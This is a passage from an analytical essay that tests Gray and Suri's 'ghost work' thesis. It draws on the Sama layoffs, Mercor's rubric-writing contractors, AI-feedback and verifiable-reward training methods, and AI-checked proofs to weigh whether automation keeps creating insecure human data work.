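Other researchers have broadened Gray's idea or shifted its emphasis. Williams and Miceli (2023) apply "ghost work" to Sama in their Just Tech essay, *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, and define the term more broadly, as undervalued labor used to develop and maintain automation. They describe three layers of invisibility. In the first, users work for free when they solve a puzzle to prove they are human or rate ChatGPT's answers. In the second, workers impersonate AI, like the people in Madagascar who watch the feeds of supposedly intelligent security cameras. In the third, companies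 send harmful, badly paid tasks to vulnerable people in poorer countries.

The Kenyan contractors belong in the third layer and Asia's chat job in the second, although Asia's job shows that the layers can overlap. Unpaid users don't fit Gray and Suri's original term, which covers paid work. Some of Williams and Miceli's evidence for the second layer is weak. They cite a survey that found no evidence of AI at 40 percent of 2,830 European startups described as AI companies, and they treat this as a sign of concealed human labor, but a startup without AI may be running ordinary software.

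They are more convincing when they argue that making workers visible isn't enough. OpenAI's Kenyan contractors became famous, but more than three years later their petition still wasn't on Parliament's list. Fairwork's score for Sama fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025, partly because the company couldn't show that it had kept all its earlier promises. Fairwork did record some gains, such as higher minimum salaries and a new overtime pay policy, but these came from a direct assessment with specific demands rather than from publicity alone.

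Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, puts more weight on why people take the work. His book *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026) follows Venezuelans who became some of the AI industry's most important data workers as their country's economy collapsed. In the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), he names Gray as a pioneer of research on data work. He chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed in web traffic data that surprisingly many visits to data work platforms came from there, and he began interviewing workers remotely during the pandemic.

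Posada argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis and insecure labor. Gray and Suri also noted workers' poor alternatives, but their definition would still apply to a well-paid freelancer in a rich country, as long as customers believed that software was doing the job. Posada focuses on the imbalance of power between a platform that can recruit almost anywhere and a worker who urgently needs the income.

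That imbalance, which the term "ghost work" doesn't capture, helps explain why the labelers objected when Sama took the project away, even though they found the text traumatic. SOMO reports that Kenya's president, who wants outsourcing firms to bring jobs, publicly assured Sama that nobody would take it to court again. Workers can be fully visible to their employer and their government and still have little power to refuse the work or improve its terms.

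## Does automation keep creating new human work, as Gray argues?

Automation has kept creating new human work so far, but unevenly. Since 2022, generative AI has created new kinds of work, much of it for lawyers, doctors and writers, and it has also taken over a good deal of the rating that people used to do. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the total amount of human work has grown, because the companies don't publish how many hours they buy.

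The paradox of automation's last mile, which Gray first described in 2015, combines three claims: the human work behind AI doesn't vanish, it moves to whatever machines can't yet do, and it stays insecure. Some of these claims could prove right and others wrong, but Gray doesn't separate them, and most of the evidence for and against them comes from other people.

### Share and volume

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks people do, because companies may use it on far more material. Suppose a service handles a million items a month and sends 10 percent of them, or 100,000, to people. The software then improves until it sends only 1 percent. If volume has meanwhile grown to 20 million items, people get 200,000, twice the original number. If it has grown to only 5 million, they get 50,000, half the original number.

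So the claim about quantity is empirical, and testing it requires figures for share, volume and time per task. Ayesha finished checking an Uber driver's photo before his passenger got in, but writing one test question for a chatbot can take hours, so the total hours of work could rise even if the number of tasks fell.

Some of the best measurements come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

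The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People therefore reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. That number would have fallen below its starting level only if the human share had dropped below 29 percent.

Much of the extra reviewing was cursory, however. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so it is hard to say that the company needed more human review than it got. But counting reversals misses many defects.

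These developers are salaried employees whose colleagues know what they do, so they aren't ghost workers. They also check finished code, whereas raters supply the feedback that trains a model. At the company, the amount of human work is growing while the share of work done by humans shrinks, but the opposite may have happened in data labeling.

### From labels to checklists

In 2019, Gray and Suri compared everyday tasks with the board game Go to explain why AI would keep needing people. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can check whether it played well without human help. It is harder to judge which wedding venue is best, because nobody could easily list everything that makes a venue good, and people would disagree about the list.

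AI companies now pay professionals to write lists of this kind. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. He reports that ordinary rating had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it. The companies have together spent billions of dollars trying to create similar tests for other professions.

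A worker first writes a request that someone in their profession might make, then a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what a good answer contains. If the request is to draft a lease, an answer might gain points for naming both parties and lose points for citing a repealed law. Other workers write an ideal answer, or explain every step they took to reach it so that a model can learn to do the same. Still others grade the rubrics, or use them to grade a chatbot's answers.

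Sometimes the client wants rubrics only for requests its model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers." These are the clearest evidence that human work moves to whatever machines can't yet do, because the worker's job is to find those things. One worker tried to stump models by asking them to build dashboards for managing a store's inventory. When her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she asked two chatbots to help her write stumpers. Data companies forbid workers from using chatbots this way because the companies are selling human expertise.

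Mercor, founded in 2023, is among the best known of these companies, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The advertised pay is far above the $4 an hour or so that Joan made on MTurk:

- Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more.
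- Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top rates at $150 and beyond.
- PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found listings at $400 for attorneys.

Most people on the platform can't be earning that for full-time work. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025. Divided among 30,000 people, that comes to about $350 a week each. The estimate is rough because the two figures date from different months and some of these people do this work alongside a regular job.

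Mercor's chief executive expects demand for specialized knowledge to keep growing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that this demand "compounds" as models improve, and announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value in 2025. Foody sells that knowledge, so his forecast deserves some suspicion. The valuation is better evidence because investors risked their own money, but it reflects the profits they expect, which are a poor measure of hours of human work.

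One of the workers in Dzieza's feature, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had the opposite experience. He had steady rubric work for a year, but late in 2025 the models became harder to stump. However obscure the theory or Indigenous language he asked about, they found the right papers. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and now struggled to finish one. Gray and Suri write that once people have trained a system, "workers move on to the next tasks engineers assign them." But five months after his project ended, he still had no work, because the new listings were for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

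### Training with fewer raters

Two training methods now let AI companies do without a human rater for each answer. In the first, AI feedback, one model judges another's answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced an influential version in *Constitutional AI*. People wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The new model produced pairs of answers, and another model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained a reward model, as human raters' choices do in RLHF.

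This method replaced human judgments of harmfulness, the part of the work most likely to expose raters to vile material. But human raters still judged which answers were helpful. People had also written about 42,500 of the harmful requests, while a model wrote the other 140,000 or so.

By 2025, AI feedback had spread to expert subjects. For *HealthBench*, a test of medical answers, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations about health. A language model then scores answers against the criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The model can keep scoring answers indefinitely without more work from the physicians. If companies use the rubrics they buy from Mercor this way, each hour of expert work now leads to many more scored answers than an hour of rating did.

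The other method, training on results a computer can check, needs no judge of quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) described a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1*. Engineers collect math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and a simple program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against the tests. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that succeeded, and the cycle repeats.

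Training of this kind raised an experimental DeepSeek model's score on a contest for strong high school math students from 15.6 to 71 percent. No one rated its answers, but people edited some of the examples that DeepSeek used to make the released version easier to read.

Proofs can work the same way. The model writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Engineers can use that verdict as the reward. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but doesn't have to grade every attempt.

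As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous open problems. Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted a central assumption about how much time a computer needs to solve a certain logic problem. A computer checked the proof. In parts of mathematics, AI now solves problems that no person had solved, so the gap that Gray and Suri call the last mile has closed there.

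People are still involved even there. According to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted another of OpenAI's computer-checked proofs that month, this one showing that an important theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. But five prominent experts are not the kind of hidden workforce Gray had in mind.

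Gray and Suri's own example, AlphaGo Zero, also counts against them. This program from Google's DeepMind started from random moves and played only against itself, as Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Gray and Suri mistakenly write that it learned by playing against its predecessor, which had studied human experts' games. They were right that wedding venues aren't like Go, but much of programming and mathematics turned out to be similar enough to Go that AI could learn from automatic checks.

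### Canceled projects and layoffs

Higher pay hasn't made the work secure. Katya, a former journalist who spoke to Dzieza under a pseudonym, took a Mercor job writing requests and rubrics. The company paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment. In November 2025 Mercor ended a larger project, in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, and then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

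Mercor replied that it offers project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Workers have filed three class-action lawsuits arguing that the company controls them so closely that it should treat them as employees.

Dzieza traces the instability to how AI companies buy data. A company discovers that its model is weak in chemistry, so it pays for chemists. Once they have produced a batch of data, the work stops while engineers check whether it helped. The company may then ask for more, want only organic chemists, or switch to biology. Mercor and its competitors keep extra people waiting because contractors cost nothing when they aren't working. This supports Gray and Suri's description of the "peaks and valleys of temporary work."

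This doesn't mean automation makes insecure jobs inevitable. The developers whom He and colleagues studied check AI's output as salaried staff. Companies could employ chemists on the same terms, or pay them for time spent waiting, but they would have to pay for idle weeks themselves.

Sama's employees had contracts, but they also lost their jobs abruptly. On April 16, 2026, the company gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Sama said that Meta had ended a major contract and that attempts to save it had failed, according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026). The lost work included labeling video, images and speech for Meta's smart glasses, as Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports.

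In February, Sama workers had told journalists that this job involved watching private footage, including people undressing and having sex. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story came out. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* says the workers got six days' notice and suggests they lost their jobs for speaking out. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Neither account blames automation, and Meta may have sent the work elsewhere, so the layoffs are good evidence that these jobs are insecure but not that AI needs fewer labelers.

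The same caution applies to MTurk, one of the four platforms in *Ghost Work*. Krista Pawloski, who began working on MTurk in 2008, wrote about its end in an October 2026 opinion piece for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. A marketplace can close because its customers have gone to competitors. Muldoon and colleagues noted in 2023 that labeling was shifting from open platforms to specialized outsourcing firms, which could promise greater accuracy.

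In the same *AI & Society* article, Muldoon and colleagues saw "no immediate sign" that data work would be automated away, because AI systems couldn't do without it. That forecast held up in the short term. Two years later, Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reported that people were still sorting and annotating thousands of examples to teach AI tasks such as writing an autopsy report.

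The reasoning has held up less well. It relied on a study from 2019, before chatbots could judge each other's answers. *Constitutional AI*, published 11 months before the article, already suggested that AI could take over some data work, including some of the most distressing. The forecast also gave little hint of how the work would change. Some of it now requires a law degree, so a Kenyan labeler laid off in 2026 can't easily apply for it.

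### Always, or for a time?

The paradox can be read strongly, to mean that AI will always need hidden workers, or weakly, to mean that each new frontier needs some of them for a time. Gray and Suri's bolder claim is closer to the strong reading because it uses the word "always." But they claim only that there will always be tasks, not that the people who do them will be hidden or even paid. The rest of the passage fits the weak reading better, since Gray and Suri write of "temporary labor markets" and leave open whether the last mile will ever end.

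The weak reading has held up well. Rubric writers barely existed when the book came out, and the linguist's year of work shows how temporary such a job can be. A more specific prediction has held up less well. Gray and Suri thought it likely that digital assistants that book flights and manage calendars would need "more and more people to step in" when the software fell short. But when OpenAI released Operator, an assistant that could use websites, in January 2025, it designed the software to hand control back to the user when it got stuck, so customers had to finish the job themselves, unpaid.

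The strong reading assumes that each new use of AI needs its own labeled examples, which was reasonable in 2019, when nearly every new use did. A current chatbot that accepts pictures can usually find a camelback couch from a written request, with no new labels. People will keep thinking of new uses for AI, as Gray and Suri say, but a new use creates work for people only if they can do that work better than existing models.

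Writing the checklists may not remain human work either. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for medical and scientific questions from reference answers, then trained another model using scores based on those rubrics.
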